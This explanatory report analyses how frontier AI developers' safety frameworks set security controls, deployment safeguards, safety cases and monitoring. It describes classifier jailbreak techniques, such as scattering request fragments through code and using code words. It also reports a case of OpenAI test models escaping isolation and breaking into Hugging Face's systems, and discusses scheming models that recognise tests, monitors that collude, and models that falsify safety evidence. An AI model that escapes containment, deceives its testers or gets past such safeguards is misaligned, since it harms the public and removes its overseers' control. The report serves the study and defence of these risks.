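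Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. This works because the weights of a large model are a very big file. Copying out a one-terabyte file would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second. At 1 megabyte per second it would take nearly 12 days, giving security staff much longer to notice.

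In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the group of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than theft to make this possible. It added that few employees might be capable of stealing the weights.

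Neither reason is fully convincing. A leak could also give many people an unguarded model, and Anthropic cannot undo a leak as it can fix a jailbreak. The number of employees who could steal the weights matters less than the chance that any of them does. If 200 people could take the weights and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a theft that year would be about 2%, twice the figure that used up Model B's entire tolerance. These numbers are invented, but a company that excludes insiders should at least estimate the real ones.

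The exclusion matters more at Anthropic's next weapons threshold, which covers models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4, because well-funded groups would have a reason to steal such a model. A company could carry out Anthropic's plan in full and still fall well short of that recommendation.

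### Why some safeguards start before release

At the High capability level, OpenAI requires security controls during development, because a model can be stolen before release, but it doesn't require safeguards against misuse until external release. At the Critical level, it requires all the safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Testing creates a second risk, because testers often switch off a model's safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing on cyberattack tasks got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The harm happened before any customer had access, so safeguards on customers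 could not have prevented it.

The incident also showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages of protection: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against both misuse and misalignment after release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, written that September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI was then still working on a framework for this.

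Google DeepMind requires a review before "high-risk" internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research or for evading oversight. High-risk uses include automating research and building the company's security systems. A model that reaches only the cyber threshold needs no such review for internal use, because the company classes cyberattacks as misuse and requires deployment measures against misuse only for outside users. The Hugging Face incident began with an internal test of cyber ability. A similar model might need a review under Google DeepMind's threshold for evading oversight, but only if the company's stealth tests work.

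Employees can also misuse a model. Internal tools often have weaker restrictions than public products, and someone with enough access could retrain the model. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from bypassing its internal usage rules. Google DeepMind currently considers background checks and ordinary access restrictions sufficient for its misuse thresholds.

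In 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stopped mentioning the possibility that a model might escape, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online post. The old policy used the term "containment", which covered both a model copying its own weights elsewhere and a person stealing them. The new one referred only to security. The 2026 version again addresses models that act against their developer, mainly by asking for an argument that they will not commit sabotage.

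### How the deployment measures work

The simplest measure is refusal training, in which a developer shows the model many dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. This stops people who ask directly, and probably most casual misuse. It is much less effective against someone who disguises the request as fiction, splits it into harmless-looking parts or keeps rewording it until one version works.

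Classifiers are meant to stop these more persistent users. One checks the request before the model sees it, and another checks the answer as the model writes it, so an attacker has to fool both classifiers as well as the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a third kind, added for GPT-5.6, that reads the model's internal activity. This could help against disguised requests, because changing the words of a request may not hide what the model is working out.

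The main drawback of classifiers is that they interfere with legitimate work. If 1 in 100,000 requests is dangerous, a classifier that catches 95% of these but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones would correctly flag 95 out of 10 million requests and wrongly flag about 10,000. Fewer than 1% of the requests it flagged would be dangerous. A developer can accept this if the classifier blocks a narrow subject that few customers ask about, but not if the customers are programmers who regularly ask about security flaws.

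The text of a request for a working exploit can't show whether the person asking is protecting a system or attacking it. Tiered access therefore gives the most dangerous abilities only to users the developer has vetted. OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, Daybreak Blue, works this way, and so do Anthropic's exemptions for trusted users. The remaining danger is that a criminal steals a vetted customer's login or works for the customer.

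Identity checks make bans harder to evade. If opening an account takes only an email address, a banned user can return in minutes. OpenAI suggests testing these checks by counting how many accounts its own testers can create before anyone notices.

Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, such as a person who asks for one component of an attack each day. Its value depends on how quickly misuse leads to harm. A ransomware gang may need a model's help for weeks, so a ban on the second day would prevent most of the damage. Someone who needs a single answer about a pathogen would already have it by then. Monitoring is therefore more useful against cybercrime than against biological weapons, where the developer must rely more on blocking answers in advance.

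In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group and admits more users as it learns how they behave. This mainly protects against weaknesses that testers missed. It works only if the developer can still withdraw access when it finds a weakness.

Danger from the model itself requires different safeguards. Developers can limit its access to passwords and the internet, require a person to approve risky actions, and run monitors that read its reasoning and stop it when it goes beyond its task. Identity checks don't help, because the person who gave the model the task may be honest.

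### Two releases and no written trigger

A developer can often relax one of these conditions if it tightens another. Anthropic's 2024 policy explicitly allowed this. It required a system open to the general public to withstand intensive attacks by experts, but accepted access controls and monitoring for a model offered to trusted users. Google DeepMind also considers the size of a release when it judges the remaining risk, since a small private release may be far less dangerous than a public one.

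Anthropic used two different combinations in 2026. In April it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which they were to use to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it restricted access because of the leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped by about seven months of usual progress, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

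On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), describes safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview, whereas these safeguards limited which of Fable 5's abilities most people could use.

Routing dangerous requests to a weaker model is as strong as vetting users only if the developer also notices repeated attempts and bans the people who make them. If vetting keeps out 99 of 100 attackers and the remaining one gets the full model, exposure is about 1%. If everyone has access but only 1 in 100 dangerous requests reaches the stronger model, exposure might also seem to be 1%, but an attacker can try again. Someone who sends 50 versions of a request, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has a 39% chance that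 at least one will.

A closed programme leaves out most of the hospitals, small companies and volunteer programmers who need to fix their software, while routing gives some honest users a worse answer. Neither reduces the need to secure the weights on Anthropic's servers, which keep all the model's abilities however the company releases it.

Anthropic took both decisions without a cyber threshold in its policy, so the policy did not require the strong safeguards the company applied. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that the 2024 version described cyber capabilities as needing "significant investigation". By July 2026 the table still had no row for them, and Anthropic's record of its April, May and July changes mentions no cyber threshold.

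This probably made people safer in the short term, and it shows that a company can respond to a danger its policy does not name. But outsiders could not have predicted the April restriction, and they had no written standard for judging whether the June safeguards justified a general release. The policy also does not oblige Anthropic to do the same for its next model. After April, Anthropic could have written a threshold based on what it had learned, for example by stating which test results would rule out public access to a model and what the routing had to achieve before access could be restored.

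### When anyone can download the weights

Most deployment measures stop working when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run and modify the model. The developer no longer sees the requests, so it can't screen them, check who sent them or ban anyone. If it releases classifiers along with the model, users can choose not to run them. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can remove it with further training.

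Publishing a model's weights also makes protecting them from theft pointless. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security level 2+ or higher for models past a threshold, but lets the company set this aside if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The framework gives no method for comparing the two and no minimum for the benefits. For the same model, the company could therefore either spend heavily to keep the weights from crime syndicates or publish them for anyone to download, including those syndicates.

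Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it in ways that a paid service does not allow, and lets hospitals run it without sending patients' data to another company. But publication cannot be reversed. A developer can first offer the model as a service for six months and watch for misuse, then publish the weights.

OpenAI treats the release of a model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment, even if it has already assessed the model. It also says that testers should fine-tune such a model (train it further on a narrow task), because attackers will be able to do the same. The relevant score is then the one measured after testers have tried to remove the model's refusals and improve the dangerous skill, which may be much higher than the original score.

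A few protections can remain in the weights. OpenAI's examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data and making a model unlearn it afterwards. A novice may be unable to add knowledge that the model never had, although an expert with the right documents might succeed. This makes filtering more promising against amateurs trying to make biological weapons than against professional hackers, whose skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

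If the developer can't rely on any safeguard on use, it can stay within the tolerance only by limiting the model's capability. With the $10 million tolerance from the earlier example, it could not publish Model A, which adds $100 million of harm when unprotected. It could only publish a model that would add less than $10 million of harm even after attackers had modified it.

### How much the mappings settle

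The most useful entries in the table are specific enough for an outsider to catch a company breaking them. If OpenAI used a High cyber model across the company without safeguards against misalignment, it would clearly have broken its own rule. Anthropic's promise about its classifiers sets a minimum, which testers could check by running the same attacks against the first version and the current one. Google DeepMind's security levels specify the kind of thief to stop, although the company takes only the goals from RAND, not the concrete measures.

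Other entries suggest safeguards without requiring particular ones. For a model past a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind lists safeguards that a developer "may include". It requires a safety case before general release, but no specific safeguard. Its security levels are also recommendations, which the company can replace with any level it judges adequate. OpenAI describes its examples of safeguards as illustrative, not as a definitive checklist. Its newer framework divides most hazards into three tiers of capability but gives one general set of safeguards, without saying which tier needs which.

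None of the mappings sets a numerical control threshold. Under the cybercrime calculation, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access, but no row specifies what share of attackers may succeed, how much effort an attack should take, or how soon the developer must notice it. As an illustration, a row that testers could check a safeguard against might require that no more than 1 in 100 attackers with $10,000 and a month to spend could get a working exploit. It might also require outside auditors to confirm every year, starting from the first internal use, that security meets RAND's level 3.

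OpenAI clearly orders a halt at the Critical level, but only until it specifies a standard. When Astra became the first model to reach that level, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out the most serious attacks and must rapidly contain unauthorised actions by the model. It did not specify an acceptable failure rate for prevention or a time limit for containment.

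Companies may have good reason not to specify every safeguard years ahead, since a list written in 2023 could not have included classifiers that did not yet exist. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future levels and asks developers to argue that their safeguards are strong enough. It acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

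## Arguing that the safeguards are enough

A developer can follow its framework exactly and still not know whether the remaining risk is tolerable. To show that it is, the developer has to connect its test results to a level of risk, which is the purpose of a safety case. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries.

The simplest safety case is that a model cannot do the dangerous task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this an inability case. It rests mainly on capability tests. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer must instead show that its safeguards stop people from using the dangerous ability.

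### Building the case

In the earlier weapons example, the inherent risk was 1 in 1,000 per year and the tolerance was 1 in 20,000. A safety case for that model starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. The developer might claim that offering this version of the model to the public for the next six months, with the current safeguards, adds no more than a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of a mass-casualty attack. If the developer later changes the model, the safeguards or who has access, the claim no longer applies.

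The developer then sets out the threat scenarios. A user could get past the safeguards on the company's service, a thief could steal the weights and publish them, or an employee could misuse an internal version with fewer restrictions. Experts have to argue that these scenarios account for nearly all of the risk, because the final figure excludes any others.

The developer needs evidence of how often each safeguard stops attackers with realistic skill and money. It also has to show that it tested the same safeguards it is using, and that its testers were at least as good as the attackers it expects.

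Combining this evidence is harder than it looks. Suppose the service relies on refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring, and each stops 90% of attacks on its own. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that get through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

But a disguise that fools the model may also fool the classifier. Suppose that a tenth of the attacks that get past the first layer get past all three. Out of 10,000 attacks, 1,000 get past the first layer, and 100 of those get past all three layers. The other 900 still face two independent layers, and 9 of them get through. In total, 109 attacks succeed, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the first estimate.

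Testing the layers separately would not reveal the problem, since each could still stop 90% of all attacks by itself. Adding a fourth layer would barely help if the same 100 attacks beat that one too. The developer has to test the whole system at once, with attackers trying to beat all of it.

The next table uses invented figures to add up the risk from the three routes. It lists a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year as 100 attacks per 100,000 years.

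| Route to harm | Attacks per 100,000 years without safeguards | Share that remains | Attacks per 100,000 years with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets past the safeguards on the service | 100 | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| A thief takes the weights and publishes them | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| An employee misuses an internal version | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.6 |
| Tolerance | | | 5 |

The residual risk is about half the tolerance, so the claim holds on these figures. The other half has to cover errors in the estimates and routes that nobody thought of, so the developer should not treat it as room for a more dangerous model.

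Finally, the developer lists what would reopen the case. Google DeepMind says it may update a safety case because of monitoring after release, including information about incidents, and it sends material updates for internal review, but it does not say which events would count. In a stricter case, the developer would name them in advance. For example, the case could lapse after six months, or as soon as someone publishes a method that defeats the safeguards, a new tool makes the model more capable, or repairs take longer than the developer assumed.

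### Control thresholds that testers can check

The developer can use the same table to work out how strong the safeguards must be. Theft and employee misuse account for 1.5 of the 5 tolerated attacks. If the developer reserves another 1.5 for routes it has missed, attacks through the service can account for at most 2. The safeguards on the service must therefore stop at least 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is their control threshold.

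A percentage like this is hard to test because it depends on which attacks the testers try. Almost any classifier would look good against clumsy attempts. A developer could instead measure the effort an attack takes, since Campos and colleagues ask only that a control threshold use a measurable signal of how well a safeguard works.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and what threshold it must reach. The framework suggests many measurements, including several in the next table, but publishes no thresholds, so those in the table's last column are invented.

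| Safeguard | What testers can measure | Possible control threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Skilled work needed to find an attack that works on most dangerous requests | At least 500 hours |
| Monitoring | Share of planted misuse that it detects, and how soon | 95% within a day |
| Repairs | Time from the first report of an attack to a fix | Two days |
| Identity checks | New accounts that a banned tester can open unnoticed | One a month |
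| Weight security | Share of the weights an intruder can copy before staff cut the connection | 1% |
| Isolation of models in training | Time needed to stop a model | One minute |

Containment is harder to evaluate than deployment measures, because thieves make few attempts and need only one to succeed. If a safety case assumes a 1% chance of theft, a developer would need to see 368 break-ins fail in a row to rule out a higher chance per attempt, by the statistical standard used earlier for capability tests. No company will stage that many realistic break-ins. A developer can instead test parts of its defence, such as how quickly staff notice an intruder, and use the results to argue that the whole defence is strong enough.

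OpenAI can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). At the 10 megabytes per second of the earlier theft example, 35 seconds is enough to copy only 0.035% of a one-terabyte file. But that figure excludes the time before the order. If staff took an hour to notice the problem, the thief or the model would already have 3.6% of the file.

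### From red-team hours to a level of risk

Effort is a useful measure only if the developer can say how much would deter an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to work this out, using a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer's safeguards include refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, bans and rewards for reporting jailbreaks. The developer also retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found attacks.

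Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. A red team, a group of people who attack the safeguards for the developer, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). Each team member's results form a curve of requests answered against hours worked.

Banning testers would interrupt this test, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost their accounts and adds a time penalty. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

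The developer then needs to know what the delay does to the risk. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice makes the same requests as before, in the same order, but takes longer. If a novice can make Q useful requests a day, then r requests take r ÷ Q days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the chance of success p shifts along the time axis:

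p with safeguards, after r ÷ Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r ÷ Q days

Suppose a novice can use three answers a day, so 90 requests take 30 days. If the safeguards add 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. If 40% of novices would keep going for 30 days but only 4% for 90, the safeguards cut the number who reach that chance of success by a factor of ten. Those percentages are invented; in a real case they would come from a survey of experts. The developer repeats the calculation for every length of attempt, multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage from each success, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

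Testing continues after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses. The developer promises to repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month of learning that the risk is heading above the tolerance. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the tolerance, because novices need time to finish their projects.

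The authors chose the one-month figure arbitrarily and call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt. But news of one might attract people who would never have tried otherwise, and the risk would then pass the tolerance sooner. For an attack that takes days, such as many cyberattacks, a one-month response would be far too slow. Skilled groups would also need a separate case, since this one covers only novices.

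The method is still clearly better than reporting that testers spent many hours and found little. It produces a risk estimate that a developer can compare with its tolerance, and critics can point to the particular input they think is wrong.

### What tests of classifiers have found

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence on a real safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the safeguard's first design, which had separate classifiers for requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around that design. Attackers scattered the pieces of a forbidden request through a longer text, such as computer code, or had the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. The answer classifier had no access to the request, so it could not detect what the code words meant.

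The researchers replaced this pair with a classifier that reads the question and the answer together, then looked for versions that needed less computing power. Red teams tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

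| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| A probe of the model's internal activity that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

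The last system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities and cost far less to run. It also blocked only 0.05% of ordinary requests, and developers are more likely to keep a safeguard that rarely annoys customers.

The evidence that the last system is more secure than the first is weaker than it looks from the rates alone. If the last system were no better than the first, and every query had the same chance of success, testers would still have had a 12% chance of finding one vulnerability or none. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through. The drop in compute use is much better established than the gain in security.

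Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got all eight answers in sufficient detail. This result is compatible with a true rate of one every 470 hours. Ten people working full time would reach 470 hours in less than two weeks, so the result does not rule out success by a small, determined group.

Whether testing finds a jailbreak also depends on who does it. People in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A safety case that relied on the programme's results would have overstated the system's strength. That overstatement may not matter if the case covers only novices working alone and the experts don't publish their method.

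An attack that gets past the safeguards may also weaken the model. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to test Claude Opus 4 under two such attacks. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A developer could count this loss in its estimate of what gets past the safeguards, but it should use the attack that weakens the model least, since attackers will look for attacks like that.

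The study also gives evidence on whether safeguards fail together. The probe and a text classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two text classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers tuned and tested the combinations on the same set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, and an attacker who adapts to the combined system might do better. Even so, the result suggests that a developer gains more from layers that work in different ways than from layers that work in the same way.

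### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about reports that put tiny probabilities on a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. The full risk has two parts:

risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is unsound × chance that it is unsound)

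Suppose a safety case finds a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the case is unsound, and that the risk would then be 1 in 100. The sum is

0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,000. The case's own figure was five times lower than the tolerance of 1 in 20,000, but the full risk is more than twice the tolerance.

Stronger safeguards would hardly change this result. Even if the case's risk estimate were zero, the total risk would still be 1 in 10,000, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the case is wrong. To meet the tolerance, the developer would have to reduce that chance to below about 0.4% or limit the harm if the case is wrong.

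A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The safety report for one American accelerator had a gap that nobody corrected until the machine had run for five years. AI safety cases are newer, and the companies that write them usually want to release the product.

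Errors can arise in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular situation or in the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that produced most of the energy, so they expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Similarly, a developer could measure every safeguard correctly and still be badly wrong because it missed a route to harm.

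The hardest number to justify is the risk if the case is unsound. In the weapons example, a mistake confined to the safeguards could not raise the risk above the inherent risk of 1 in 1,000. Using that figure instead of 1 in 100 gives a total of about 1 in 50,000, which is within the tolerance. The risk could reach 1 in 100 only if the developer had also badly underestimated the inherent risk, for instance by misjudging what the model can do. Checking the capability assessment may therefore be more useful than testing the classifiers again.

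One objection is that an error could also mean the true risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, correcting almost any error will raise it. They recommend adding a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the original calculation falls to about 1 in 91,000.

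Physicists made two independent arguments that any black holes created at the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. They gave reasons to think the black holes would evaporate, and separately showed that if dangerous ones could survive, cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. An AI developer could likewise pair tests of its safeguards with evidence that laboratories and suppliers would stop an attacker who got past the safeguards. Two arguments that rely on the same capability test would not be independent.

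A developer can also compare its predictions with smaller, more common incidents. If a safety case implies one successful minor misuse a year and monitoring finds twenty in a month, something in the case is wrong.

### How three companies define enough

None of the three largest published frameworks states a risk figure that a safety case must meet. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and in September 2026 it had to apply this standard to Astra, its first model at the Critical level. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm, the tests of its safeguards and the risk already posed by other companies' models, then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

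The framework lets OpenAI address each known route to harm with one or more of three claims: malicious users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, monitors will catch them in time, or the people with access will not misuse it. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what it means in practice to minimise risk sufficiently. The new version also dropped OpenAI's earlier plan to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. That plan was a serious mistake, because a model that refuses a plain question may well answer a disguised one.

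Google DeepMind allows the external release of a model that has crossed a misuse threshold if it judges that its deployment measures have reduced the residual risk to "an acceptable level". It considers how well the safeguards work, how large the release is, how often people have tried similar misuse and how much risk the release adds. This standard is nearly circular, because the risk is acceptable when the company judges it acceptable.

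Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed requirements. Its early policies listed controls, its 2024 policy put more weight on outcomes, and in 2026 it began asking for a "strong argument". For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says a developer should argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", whether they use the product or steal the weights. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and expects to meet it for these weapons, but does not guarantee it.

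The company's firmer promise is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must analyse the absolute risk remaining from each threat after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also describe noteworthy cases in which the company's practices differed from those in the previous report. This is more demanding than a list of controls, because a company could install every control on a list without estimating the remaining risk. It is also harder to enforce, because readers can check whether a control exists more easily than they can agree on whether an argument is strong.

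*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk sounds "necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level". The phrase describes any adequate safeguard but doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular safeguard is adequate. A company could apply it to safeguards that stop 90% of attacks or 99.9%. "Acceptable" and "strong" have the same problem.

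Companies can fairly answer that detailed lists go out of date, and the classifier tests support them. A rule written in early 2025 that required separate classifiers for requests and answers would have locked in a design that cost almost 30 times as much as its later replacement and probably protected less well. This is a reason to avoid prescribing methods, but not to leave out the result they must achieve. A requirement that a universal jailbreak take at least 500 hours of skilled work would have applied equally well to every system in the table.

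Numbers can go out of date too, especially if AI tools make it quicker to find jailbreaks. A company would then have to revise the number and explain why, so outsiders could at least see that the standard had changed.

### When the model itself is the threat

Testers can imitate a criminal fairly well, because both want the same thing from the model, but they have a harder time imitating a model that pursues its own aims. Clymer and colleagues could largely set this problem aside, partly because a model would have little reason to help a novice commit mass murder and partly because models in 2025 did not seem able to deceive testers reliably. Neither reason helps much in arguing that a highly capable model will not sabotage its developer.

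Under its framework, OpenAI would accept evidence that a model behaves well when testers tempt it to do harm and that earlier models had no unexpected failures. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that such evidence cannot show that a model isn't scheming (hiding its aims until it can act on them). The model might recognise tests and pass any number of them, or it might take harmful actions too rarely to show up in tests. If it did so once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing, but the model would take about 100 harmful actions over 10 million tasks in real use.

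Developers can get better evidence by assuming that the model is hostile and testing whether the controls would hold. OpenAI suggests that testers train a model to misbehave, or act as the model themselves, and measure what share of harmful actions the monitors catch. It also suggests testing the real model against weaker versions of the controls. If the model tries hard and can't escape those, it probably can't escape the stronger ones either, but a model that is holding back would also fail to escape.

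Safeguards may also fail together in new ways. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, both may have the same hidden aim, and the monitor may let harmful actions pass. A monitor from another developer, or a simple program that limits what the model can reach, is less likely to share the fault.

Anthropic expects the first safety cases against sabotage to be fairly simple and to rely heavily on what models cannot do. As models improve, developers will need to combine restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how models tend to behave. OpenAI calls safety cases for training an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

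By the time AI can automate research, it may also be doing much of the analysis for safety cases. Anthropic says that developers should then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. Honest mistakes are about as likely in a safety case for a harmless model as in one for a dangerous model, but a model that can falsify evidence is most likely to do so when it has something to hide. This makes the two-part calculation of risk more worrying, because the chance that the case is unsound would be highest when the harm from relying on it would be greatest.

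## One model from warning to release: OpenAI's Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at Critical, the highest capability level in its framework. The company said on 7 August 2026 that the model might reach this level, and released it on 3 September. In between, it delayed some training, tightened the security of its research systems and tested new safeguards. It published enough results for outsiders to check most of its reasoning, but not its final judgement that the remaining risk was low enough.

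### The breach that came first

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking ability, and the incident influenced much of what the company later did with Astra. Astra was not involved. Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, and that the company did not know about the breach until a week later. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

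OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, but it had been testing the models without those safeguards.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

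### Twenty-seven days

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work that fell short of stricter controls |
| 18 August | Described a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and promised to revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run it had paused |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient |
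| 3 September | Released Astra with advanced cyber uses restricted |

OpenAI based its first decision on a few days of tests and expert opinion. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI encrypted the model's weights, isolated its test environments and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk.

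OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because they don't have to prove that the model is doing harm before they stop it. A dangerous run could still continue for about an hour after the first detection, but that is far better than a week.

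The training run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so the company was already building a successor when it released the first version six days later.

### Why OpenAI judged Astra Critical

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

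OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Astra may have encountered many of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one.

OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model whose cyber abilities OpenAI considers comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol's, succeeded in at most 5.5%. The two tests are scored differently, but the drop from 100% on the older test to 31.5% on the newer one suggests that the older test is a poor guide to performance on new flaws. Astra also found two unreported flaws during the newer test.

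The strongest evidence came from laboratory tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and ordinary research tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it had broken through the defences of a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

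Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not succeed against any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

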